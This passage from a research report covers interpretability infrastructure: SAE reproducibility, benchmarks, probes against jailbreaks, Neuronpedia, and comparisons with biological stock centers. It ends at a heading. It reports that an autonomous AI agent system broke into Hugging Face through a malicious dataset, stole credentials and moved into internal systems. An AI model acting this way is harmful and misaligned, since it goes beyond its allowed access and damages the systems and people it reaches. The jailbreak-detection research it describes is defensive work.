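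The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, against an average of 0.72 for all latents. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the other SAE might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish such citations.

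How much SAEs trained from different seeds agree depends on their design and training. Agreement was lower for larger SAEs and for those with more latents active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose did not measure agreement for JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope. If the released Gemma Scope SAEs all started from one seed, measuring it would require training new ones with a different seed and comparing them.

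The toy SAE from earlier suggests why seeds matter. It can represent "keys" with one latent or two, and the training loss is nearly the same. Training a real SAE involves a huge number of such choices, and the starting weights can affect how each is settled. Two SAEs may then perform about equally well with different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes much the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

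### Breaking up Einstein

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete list of the model's features, none of which could be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and took two more from Gemma Scope.

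Their first technique, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves. In the toy example, the activation at "keys" was (3.5, 4). A small SAE with only the plural latent can reconstruct (3.5, 0), which leaves a squared error of 16. Adding a lock latent at strength 4 removes the error, so the lock latent supplies information the small SAE lacked. Adding a second plural latent at strength 3.5 instead gives (7, 0) and raises the error to 28.25, because both latents add the same information.

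Leask and colleagues found two kinds of latent in the larger SAEs. In GPT-2 small, some latents had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE. Adding these to the smaller SAE tended to improve it, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The rest mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already had, in a different form. Some of these resembled several of its latents, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them.

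To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The meta-latents for the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent split into sports, references to Ireland and words that start with R. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

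The decomposition is rough, since the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. But they closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so the parts are probably not an artifact of the second SAE. Whether "Einstein" is one latent or several therefore depends on how many latents the researcher chose. This matters for any claim based on counting latents, such as the finding that hundreds of thousands of them carry evidence of an inserted concept in a Gemma 3 model. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Gemma Scope makes that fairly easy because it includes several widths for some layers.

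### Better training, by some measures

Researchers may be able to fix some of these faults by changing what they train SAEs to do. One of the faults is feature absorption. In the toy SAE with a threshold of 4.5, the plural latent was active at "lamps" but not at "keys", where the "keys" latent was active instead. Anyone who read only the examples that activate the plural latent would label it "plural nouns" and miss the exceptions. In real SAEs, a latent for words that start with S may be active on most such words but not on a seemingly arbitrary few.

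Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent this. In training, the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The error to minimize is

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

summed over several group sizes m, where x̂_m uses only the first m latents. If "plural nouns" is in the smallest group and "keys" is not, the plural latent has to be active at "keys", because the small group has no other way to represent it. General concepts then tend to go to the early latents and specific ones to the later latents.

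*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with six others. The researchers trained over 200 SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. One measure starts with a classifier meant to recognize people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers ablate the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and see how much the classifier's accuracy on professions recovers. Another measure tests whether changing a few latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

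On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than the best designs with the same number of active latents. But at the usual levels of sparsity, they came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption and both of the tests just described. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their size increased, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. A developer who judged SAEs only by sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected the design that separated concepts best. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2.

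However, the advantage on the profession test disappeared in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions too weakly for the test to work, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma. That is plausible, but with only two models it's hard to rule out that the advantage is specific to Gemma. Either way, the choice of model affected which tool looked best.

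By 2026 researchers were also questioning the benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of its measures. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, and Garriga-Alonso argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to show whether one design improves on another. They built artificial activations from known features so they could check directly whether an SAE had found those features. Familiar problems reappeared, including SAEs that reconstructed activations well but had poor latents. One design improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise without learning the true features. These results support the main lesson of SAEBench, even if its finer rankings are unreliable. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs may hold up despite the criticism, since Karvonen and colleagues put it at 30 to 40% on some measures.

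### Are the latents useful?

If latents correspond to concepts in the model, researchers should be able to use them to detect a concept or to make the model talk about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma Scope's SAEs with simpler methods on both tasks, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts per layer came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, so one might expect the comparison to favor the SAEs.

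For detection, each method had to distinguish passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't. For steering, the researchers added a direction to the model's activations while it responded to an unrelated instruction. A language model then rated the response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a fluent response without the concept scored zero.

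The simplest rival was the difference in means,

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it),

which needs only a few dozen examples of each kind. A linear probe also learns a single direction from labeled examples, but chooses it to separate the two groups as well as possible. Averaged over the four layers, some of the results were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
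|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same SAEs. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent from labeled examples instead of by its description, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAEs' disadvantage at detection therefore came from bad descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, so the detection task may not require much understanding of the model. Choosing the latent from examples didn't improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best method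 at detection and among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept doesn't necessarily produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs. They labeled latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 9B model with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent got the label "baseball", for example, if it was active in most posts with that tag and few others. For each forum, they filtered for latents likely to affect the output and kept only the 50 best matches. For several forums, these latents steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better. Latents picked at random and labeled with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as before.

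This shows that some Gemma Scope latents steer well, but the typical latent may not. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the most promising of about 131,000 latents in each SAE, and their simple labels also improved prompting. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their old descriptions, so better labels explain only part of the gain. The LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags.

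A Stanford-led team made the criticism and two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark answered it, both using SAEs they could download for free. The Danish experiment took less than a day on one machine for most forums. Outsiders could not have run either study on Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Some of the most damaging evidence came from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, their 2025 notes on the work, compares ordinary linear probes, which use every number in an activation, with probes that use only a few SAE latents. The final test used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The SAE probes did worse than the linear probes, which were nearly perfect and needed little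 compute. The team had expected the SAE probes to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because a probe restricted to meaningful concepts should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. The result was part of the reason the team turned away from fundamental SAE research.

One task can't settle whether SAEs are useful, especially when the simple method left so little room for improvement. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets, including difficult conditions in which the researchers had expected SAEs to help. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising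 results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

### Concepts nobody has labeled

In all these comparisons, somebody had already named a concept and collected examples of it. The probe was trained on those examples to do exactly what the test measures, while the SAE was trained without them, so it isn't surprising that the probe does better. But a researcher who doesn't know what to look for has no examples to train a probe on, and an SAE can at least supply candidates. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues, whom *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, make this argument in the title of a 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

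This is a reasonable defense, and it fits how researchers have used Gemma Scope to look for unexpected effects of fine-tuning. It also means that a latent is only a suggestion, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an SAE trained with another seed, a comparison with a random network, or an experiment on the model. In work on successor heads in Pythia-1.4B, for example, an SAE suggested that one head's inputs represented the last digit of a number, and Gould and colleagues checked this by editing the digit in those inputs. Their result would stand even if an SAE with a different seed had divided the digits differently.

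## Do these releases do the work of a stock center?

Laboratories that order a strain from the same stock center share any fault in it, as do groups that download the same SAE. Biologists therefore expect the center to do more than ship strains. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a nonprofit that scientists founded in 1925, describes its work as acquiring, preserving, authenticating and distributing materials, according to the National Academies' *The American Type Culture Collection*. It supplies microorganisms, viruses, and animal and plant cells to laboratories in many fields, while fly and worm researchers have their own centers.

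Interpretability researchers have no single stock center, but an unplanned combination of groups does much of the same work. A company stores the models, a website provides descriptions of the latents, and volunteers and small teams write most of the software.

### What the fly and worm centers do

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center keeps living fruit flies at Indiana University. Its collection descends from one that T. H. Morgan's research group started early in the twentieth century. Kathleen Matthews took it over when it had fewer than 2,000 strains, and by June 2026 it had more than 91,000 documented stocks, according to Indiana University's *Major gift to establish endowment for IU Drosophila Stock Center* (2026). In 2022 the staff sent out over 170,000 subcultures (samples of flies taken from a stock). More than 3,900 research groups in 72 countries use the center, according to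 the university.

Fees from these groups cover about 80% of the cost of the center's services, according to the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center's *Funding Sources*, and the NIH and the university cover the rest. NIH RePORTER's *Resource Component* lists the NIH's 2024 grant for acquiring, maintaining and distributing the flies as $762,138. In 2026 Matthews's widower gave $500,000 for a permanent endowment.

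Staff at the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center choose stocks carefully because each one costs money for as long as they keep it alive. The center's *Acquisition Policy* rules out stocks that only one or two laboratories are likely to want, and those of mainly historical interest. The staff also discard obsolete stocks to make room for new ones.

Worms are easier to keep because they survive freezing. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, now at the University of Minnesota, has more than 27,000 strains and fills about 30,000 requests a year with four full-time and two part-time staff. *From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the staff check each new strain against established benchmarks, rid it of contaminants and freeze several samples in liquid nitrogen. They divide the samples between two buildings in case of fire or flood, and keep a complete copy of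 the collection in Colorado. Strains frozen for over 40 years can still be thawed and bred.

The center also saves laboratories the work of packing and mailing worms to everyone who requests them. Robert Horvitz's laboratory, which worked out much of the genetics of programmed cell death, has made tens of thousands of strains. The center has taken 917 of them, and other researchers have requested these 40,830 times, or about 45 times per strain.

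### The wrong cells

Cell biologists learned from contaminated cultures that someone has to check the identity of shared cells. In 1951 researchers in Baltimore took cancer cells from a patient, Henrietta Lacks, and grew them into HeLa, the first human cell line that could divide indefinitely. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* reports that in the early years laboratories passed cells to one another informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray cells can take over another culture. In 1967 Stanley Gartler reported that HeLa had replaced 18 supposedly different cell lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later found it in more than 40. Many of their colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

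Misidentified cell lines are still a problem. The February 2026 edition of an international register lists 608 of them, according to *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* (Weiskirchen, 2026). HeLa is the contaminant in 145, and 73 contain cells from the wrong species. For 560 of the lines, no authentic stock is known, so nobody can repeat an experiment on the right cells.

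Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 papers based on cell lines from an earlier edition of the register. They thought up to a tenth of these might be false hits, but considered the total conservative because they could search only titles, abstracts, keywords and citations. One of the lines was ALVA-31, which researchers established in 1993 from what they believed was a new sample of prostate cancer. In 2001 others showed that it was identical to another prostate cancer line, PC-3. Of the 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the mistake. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3, which was the same line, to check that the effect was not specific to one type of cell.

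Laboratories keep making new mistakes, so checking the register is not enough. The testing company NorthGene found that 4.7% of the immortalized human cell lines it authenticated in 2024 were misidentified, and 2.4% in 2025. According to *Cell line authentication*, the company's account of this work, the register listed none of the misidentified lines.

### Keeping and checking a model

Hugging Face does most of the storage and distribution for language models. The company's website hosts more than 3 million models, according to NVIDIA, and all three releases in this report are among them. Researchers don't have to order anything or pay a fee. In mid-2026 Pythia-70M alone had more downloads in a month than the number of fly samples that Bloomington sent out in all of 2022. (That comparison flatters Pythia, since many downloads are probably automated programs fetching the same file again.)

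Of a stock center's jobs, language model releases do best at supplying identical copies. Biologists have to breed a strain to keep it, and breeding changes it. The standard laboratory worm, N2, spent many years on agar plates before anyone froze it. Researchers compared it with worms from the same wild sample that another laboratory had kept in liquid, and identified several mutations that had become fixed in N2. *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* reports that some of these seem to be adaptations to life on the plates. Interpretability research has not changed GPT-2 small in this way. Its weights are the same as in 2019, and a copy of a copy is identical to the original.

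Copies of a model are also easy to check. A program can convert a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, that almost certainly changes if a single digit in the file changes. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file. If two researchers get the same hash from their copies of Pythia-160M, they have the same weights, and the check takes seconds. A cell biologist has to compare DNA profiles, and should repeat this regularly because cells in the laboratory can be contaminated at any time.

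But checking a file's hash doesn't show whether the file has the right name. In 2023, EleutherAI reused the names of its Pythia models for new weights, and both the old and new files were intact. A name can also be ambiguous. On Hugging Face, the model that researchers call GPT-2 small is listed as "gpt2", which could be taken for the whole family. Worm laboratories need an official designation before they can name strains or genetic variants, so two laboratories can't easily give different worms the same name. Language models have no such system, and the people who upload them choose the names.

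Hugging Face keeps the earlier versions of a file and gives each version a code. Researchers can avoid ambiguity about which version they used, but only if they include the code in their papers.

The remaining failures involve the code and data used with the weights. Software goes out of date even when the model stays the same. Hanna and colleagues ran their greater-than experiments with rust-circuit, which never became a standard library, so anyone who wants to rerun them may have to get old code working or rewrite it. Data can disappear too, as the Pile did from its public host. Unlike a frozen worm, which needs little more than a compatible freezer, a frozen language model is of limited use without working code and, for some questions, its training text.

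### One latent on Neuronpedia

A strain is much more useful with a record of what is in it. Bloomington's catalog lists the genetic components of each stock and links them to FlyBase, a database where curators collect published findings about fly genes. The closest equivalent for language models is Neuronpedia, which has a page for each latent in many of the public SAEs.

Neuronpedia's page for latent 1503 in one of Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small is a fairly typical example. Its address gives the model, the SAE and the latent's number (GPT2-Small, 6-RES-JB, 1503). "6-RES-JB" stands for layer 6, the residual stream and Bloom's initials. The SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and uses an ordinary ReLU. The page also lists the Hugging Face file that holds the SAE and the point in the network where it reads activations, "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre", which is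 TransformerLens's name for the residual stream just before layer 6. These details let another researcher find the same latent without writing to Bloom.

GPT-3.5-turbo's description of the latent is "mentions of the word 'Fly' with varying intensities", and GPT-4o-mini's is much the same. To show when a latent is active, Neuronpedia runs it on a sample of text, in this case 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, or about 3.1 million tokens. The latent's density is 0.018%, so it was active on about 570 tokens if that figure comes from the same sample.

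The page also shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. To calculate this, one multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, as if the direction went straight to the output and later layers did nothing with it. The ten tokens that rise most are:

| Token | Effect on score | Token | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1.08 | knit | 0.93 |
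| weights | 0.98 | cat | 0.91 |
| leaf | 0.97 | weight | 0.88 |
| back | 0.97 | whe | 0.86 |
| trap | 0.94 | wings | 0.85 |

Most of these make a word when they follow "fly": flywheel, flyweight, flyleaf, flyback, flytrap. "Knit" gives Flyknit, a fabric for running shoes, and "cat" is probably the beginning of "flycatcher". So the latent seems to help GPT-2 small finish a word that starts with "Fly". Neither description mentions this, presumably because both models were given only the text on which the latent is active. Heap and colleagues found that an SAE can have a clean latent for a single word even if the network has learned nothing. But a network with random weights would connect "Fly" with "wheel" only by chance, so the second half of the record is better evidence of learning than the first.

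This record is useful, but unlike a FlyBase entry, it contains no findings from papers. The page has space for comments but showed none, so a reader who spots the flywheel has no earlier note to build on. Attention heads are even less well documented. No public database seems to collect the published findings on each head in GPT-2 small, although there are only 144. Someone who wants to know about head 10.7 has to find the IOI paper, the copy suppression paper and the next-day study separately, and then work out that they are about the same head.

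### Common tools, and models too big for a laptop

To get the same results, researchers also need to handle a model in the same way. TransformerLens gives every activation in a supported model a standard name, so Neuronpedia can use these names in its records. SAELens, a library that Bloom started, does a similar job for SAEs. It can train new SAEs and load many published ones by name, along with the model, layer and site each belongs to. People who have trained an SAE can propose adding it to the library's list.

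Such tools make choices that their users may not notice. TransformerLens, for example, has by default adjusted GPT-2's weights as it loads them, so that the numbers in the residual stream always average zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions, because every later component in GPT-2 starts by subtracting the average anyway, but it can change which latents in an SAE are active. If a vector in the original model is (5, 1, 3), its average is 3, and the adjusted version is (2, −2, 0). A latent with the encoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would compute 3.8 from the original and −0.4 from the adjusted version, so with a ReLU it would be active only in the original. Two groups could therefore start with identical weights and the same SAE but disagree about which latents are active. If both load everything through the same library with the same settings, they avoid this problem, but they may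 not learn that there was a choice.

Another difficulty is that many open models are too large for most laboratories to run. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 810 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics processor can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, addresses this by keeping large models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on her own machine, such as replacing the output of one layer with a saved value. A library called NNsight sends the instructions to NDIF, whose computers run the model with that change and return only the numbers she asked for.

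No stock center offers remote access like NDIF's, since geneticists can have the flies sent to them. NDIF is more like a telescope that astronomers at many universities share. Remote access matters less for the three releases, which are popular partly because people can run them locally. NDIF is most useful to a researcher who has found something in GPT-2 small and wants to test it on a much larger model. It can't help with models whose developers keep the weights private.

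### Does anyone have to give anything back?

Researchers who take strains from the worm center also give it new ones that others might need. Ambros and colleagues trace this habit to the field's early days, when worm researchers shared unpublished results in a newsletter called *The Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Researchers also have practical reasons to donate. The Drosophila Genomics Resource Center, which distributes DNA and cell lines, notes in *Submitting Reagents to the DGRC* that depositing materials is a way for fly researchers to meet the NIH's requirements for sharing them. The center credits donors on its website and will tell them how often others have requested their materials, so that they can mention it in grant applications.

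Language models don't seem to have anything as organized as a stock center. Researchers can download GPT-2 small without opening an account with a center that might later ask for something in return. Journals and conferences encourage researchers to publish their code, but there doesn't seem to be a rule, or even a widely stated expectation, that groups using Gemma Scope should publish the SAEs they train or report the faulty latents they find.

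Many people release their tools and models, including Bloom, Hanna, the team at Fudan University and the Stanford researchers who retrained GPT-2, though Goodfire kept its attribution-graph software for internal use. Citations and a good reputation may be enough to motivate people to release new tools, but they are a weaker reason to correct a description on Neuronpedia or keep an old library running. A stock center pays staff to do that kind of work.

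Hugging Face is also far less selective than Bloomington. Storing another file costs little, so almost anyone can upload a model without showing that others will want it. This helps an independent developer share a set of SAEs for a new Qwen model. But no one has checked those SAEs the way the worm center's staff would check a new strain, and a high download count doesn't replace that check.

### Who owns the collection?

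Google released the Gemma Scope SAEs under a Creative Commons license that requires users only to credit the source. Google's terms of use for the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models are stricter. They forbid certain uses, require anyone who passes on the weights to pass on the restrictions too, and allow Google to restrict uses that violate them. An SAE is of little use without its model, so the stricter terms effectively govern both. GPT-2 and Pythia have much more permissive licenses. Worm researchers are used to restrictions like Gemma's. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center doesn't allow users to pass its strains to another organization without written consent, and it charges companies $150 per strain and universities $10.

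Neuronpedia is a small project that has depended on grants, including from funders of AI safety research such as the Long-Term Future Fund. It has no equivalent of Bloomington's user fees, which would continue if a grant ended. The site offers its data for export, and its developers have published the code, so another group could rebuild it, though that group would also need money to run it.

Hugging Face's position changed twice in the summer of 2026. In July an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran hidden code when the company's computers processed it. The code let the attackers steal credentials and move into several internal systems. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). A service that accepts files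 from nearly everyone has to open some of them, so the attack was like a contaminated deposit that infects the stock center itself.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger statement about its own software packages, which it said it had verified as clean. Nobody seems to have reported an altered copy of GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma since. Anyone who downloaded a model before July can check independently by comparing that copy's hash with the hash of a new download. To make a similar comparison, a cell biologist in 1967 would have needed an uncontaminated sample from before HeLa spread, and no such sample exists for hundreds of cell lines.

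On September 3, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised to keep the platform open and not to require developers to use its hardware (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). There are commercial reasons to believe these promises. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argued that cheaper, more competitive models would leave more of the profit to chip makers, and another thought Hugging Face needed a richer owner to grow. Free models are good for Nvidia's business at present, but a small, seven-year-old model creates very little demand for chips, and Nvidia could keep the platform open without storing every old file on it forever.

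Public funding isn't necessarily safer, even for a field as established as fly research. In May 2025 the NIH ended all its grants to Harvard University, including the one that supported FlyBase, the field's main reference database, and its teams in Indiana and at Cambridge in England. By March 2026 the American teams had their funding back, but the Cambridge team, which curates new findings, did not. FlyBase (2026) asked fly laboratories for annual contributions and warned that the database would otherwise be frozen in its current state.

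The models would survive a similar crisis better than their records would. So many people have copies of GPT-2 small that someone could put it back online within hours. The larger releases would be easier to lose, because few researchers have a reason to keep a full copy. At two bytes per parameter, all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-12B take up about 3.7 terabytes, and Gemma Scope 2, with over a trillion parameters, takes up at least two terabytes. The worm center pays for a second copy of its whole collection in another state, but interpretability researchers seem to have no similar backup for their models.

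Taken one at a time, the functions of a stock center compare as follows:

| Function | Who or what performs it for language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute material | Hugging Face, free of charge | Met |
| Keep material unchanged | exact copying of files | Met |
| Authenticate material | hashes for files, but nobody controls names | Partly met |
| Catalog what is known | Neuronpedia for latents, no equivalent for attention heads | Partly met |
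| Accept and select deposits | Hugging Face accepts nearly everything and selects little | Partly met |
| Support common handling | TransformerLens and SAELens, for the models they cover | Partly met |
| Give access to large models (no biological equivalent) | NDIF, for open weights only | Partly met |
| Expect users to contribute | voluntary releases, with no stated norm | Unmet |
| Guarantee long-term preservation | scattered private copies and one company's promise | Unmet |

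## Did shared models and tools speed up the field?

A resource can be popular without speeding up research. Biologists cite a paper more often when the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) stocks the cells it describes. This could be because ATCC makes the cells easier to use, or because it tends to acquire the most important ones. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-2 small. Perhaps researchers learned more because they all had this model and its tools, or perhaps the field was growing anyway and its new members needed a model to study. Distinguishing these explanations requires an estimate of what researchers would have done without the shared resource. Economists have made such estimates for cell lines and engineered mice, but there is no well-known equivalent for language models.

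### Cell lines that moved

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three collections of cell lines that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to how useful the cells were. Two of them, at the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, moved in the early 1980s because those institutions were short of money. The third began to move in 1994, when Adi Gazdar left the US National Cancer Institute for a university in Texas. Furman and Stern used ATCC's records to find the 108 papers that first described the cell lines, and paired each with a paper on a similar subject from the same journal and year.

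Other laboratories could get these cells before the move, so the study measures what a large, professionally run center adds beyond what a smaller collection provides, not the effect of first gaining access.

Furman and Stern used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper gets 8 citations a year before its cells move to ATCC and 12 a year afterward. Its partner, whose materials stay where they are, goes from 4 to 3, since interest in most papers fades. The first paper's citations grew by a factor of 1.5 while its partner's shrank by a factor of 0.75, so the estimated effect of the move is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, a gain of 100%. Furman and Stern call this gain the marginal effect. The gap of 8 against 4 existed before the move, so the move can't have caused it, and they call that gap the selection effect.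 Someone who compared only the later years, 12 against 3, might credit ATCC with a fourfold difference.

In practice, they fitted a model to all the years together. In a simplified form, it is

expected citations = exp(a + b + c + ψM),

where a is a constant for each paper, b depends on the calendar year and c on the paper's age. M is 1 once the cells are available from ATCC and 0 before that, so the gain is e^ψ − 1. They treated the three years around each move separately, because news of a move spread early and some cells took two years to become available.

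The marginal effect was between 57% and 135%, depending on the version of the statistical model, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The selection effect was also large. In one analysis from a 2010 draft by Furman and Stern, papers linked to ATCC received 112% more citations than their partners regardless of the move, and about 70% more again after it. Together, these effects gave the linked papers about 3.6 times as many citations (2.12 × 1.7), and selection accounts for more than half of that difference on a multiplicative scale. A 2006 working paper by Furman and Stern found similar gains, from just over 50% to more than 125%.

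The 2010 draft also describes several checks. Furman and Stern found no clear upward trend in the papers' citations relative to their partners in the nine years before the move, which suggests that the later gain wasn't just a continuation of an earlier one. The gain was about 40% soon after the move and more than 125% ten years later. Closely related papers by the same authors also gained some citations. They should have lost citations if researchers had just switched to ATCC's cells from similar ones, which would raise some citation counts without adding any research. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98%.

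The study's main weakness is that its 108 papers come from only three moves, and the two in the early 1980s account for 102 of them. If something else in those years favored research on tumor cells over the subjects of the partner papers, it would look like an effect of ATCC. Citations are also only a rough measure of progress. Still, the study is far better evidence than a list of discoveries that happened to use cells from ATCC.

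The gain was 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. Furman and Stern think this is partly because a center vouches for its materials, which matters more when readers don't already trust the journal. If they are right, hosting SAEs on Hugging Face may bring only part of the benefit, since nobody checks most of them. The 2006 working paper found smaller gains for materials that cost more, which is more encouraging for models that are free to download.

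Furman and Stern also compared the cost of gaining a citation through new research with the cost of gaining one by depositing materials. They assumed that a deposit costs $10,000 and that a citation from new research costs $2,887. Depositing the materials from a typical paper by a biology department outside the top ten would add 9.7 citations over five years, at about $1,030 each, or roughly a third of the cost. For the papers in their own sample, deposits were more than ten times cheaper. MIT News mentions only this factor of ten, which is the most favorable case. Furman and Stern acknowledge that the calculation is rough, and it treats all citations as equally valuable.

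### Mice with fewer strings attached

A second study was about legal barriers. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. The Cre-lox method lets researchers delete a gene in particular tissues, and "Onco" mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academic researchers needed costly licenses and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the NIH that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

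*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an early draft of the study, tracked citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 mice. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, in which researchers had disabled a gene by another method. That method was patented, but the owner did not enforce the patent. Mouse researchers usually cite the original paper whenever they use a mouse, so these citations measure use better than most citations do.

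After the agreements, citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years that Murray and colleagues counted and 43% later. Most of it came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse's paper before rose by 38%, compared with 13% for those who had, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The later papers also covered subjects that nobody had studied with those mice before. The American Economic Association's summary of the final version reports no sign that researchers created fewer new mice once others could use them so cheaply.

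Gemma Scope lowered a different barrier, the cost of computing. If researchers respond in the same way, it should mainly bring in people who could not have trained a full set of SAEs themselves and lead to work on new questions. Chopra's study of fine-tuning and the Danish work on steering both fit this prediction. But newcomers are easy to find in a growing field, so two examples don't show that Gemma Scope made them more common. GPT-2 small and Pythia were free from the start, so we can't compare research before and after a restriction ended.

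### What the usage figures can and can't show

A similar estimate for interpretability would require a count of how many papers studied each model in each year. No systematic count is widely known, so statements about how heavily the field relies on GPT-2 small, including those by its critics, are based mostly on familiarity with the literature.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much researchers use a model. Automated programs probably account for many of Pythia-70M's downloads, and a lab that keeps a copy of a model may need to download it only once in several years.

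Citations are less informative about the use of language models than about the use of mice. People cite the GPT-2 paper in histories of language models, in work on text generation and in comparisons of test scores, often without running the model. They may also use GPT-2 small through TransformerLens and cite the library or the IOI paper instead. A careful count would have to establish which weights each study used, for instance by searching its code for the model's name. The search results would need some manual checking because the name "gpt2" is ambiguous.

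There is better evidence that people now use the tools to learn the subject. ARENA, a program that trains people for technical work in AI safety, used the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs in its teaching material. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said that ARENA would replace them with the new ones, and the release included a Colab tutorial. A student who learns to work with SAEs on Gemma has a good reason to use Gemma for a first project. That could speed up the project considerably, but it would also increase the number of papers on Gemma even if the student would have done equally good work on another model.

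### Other reasons for growth

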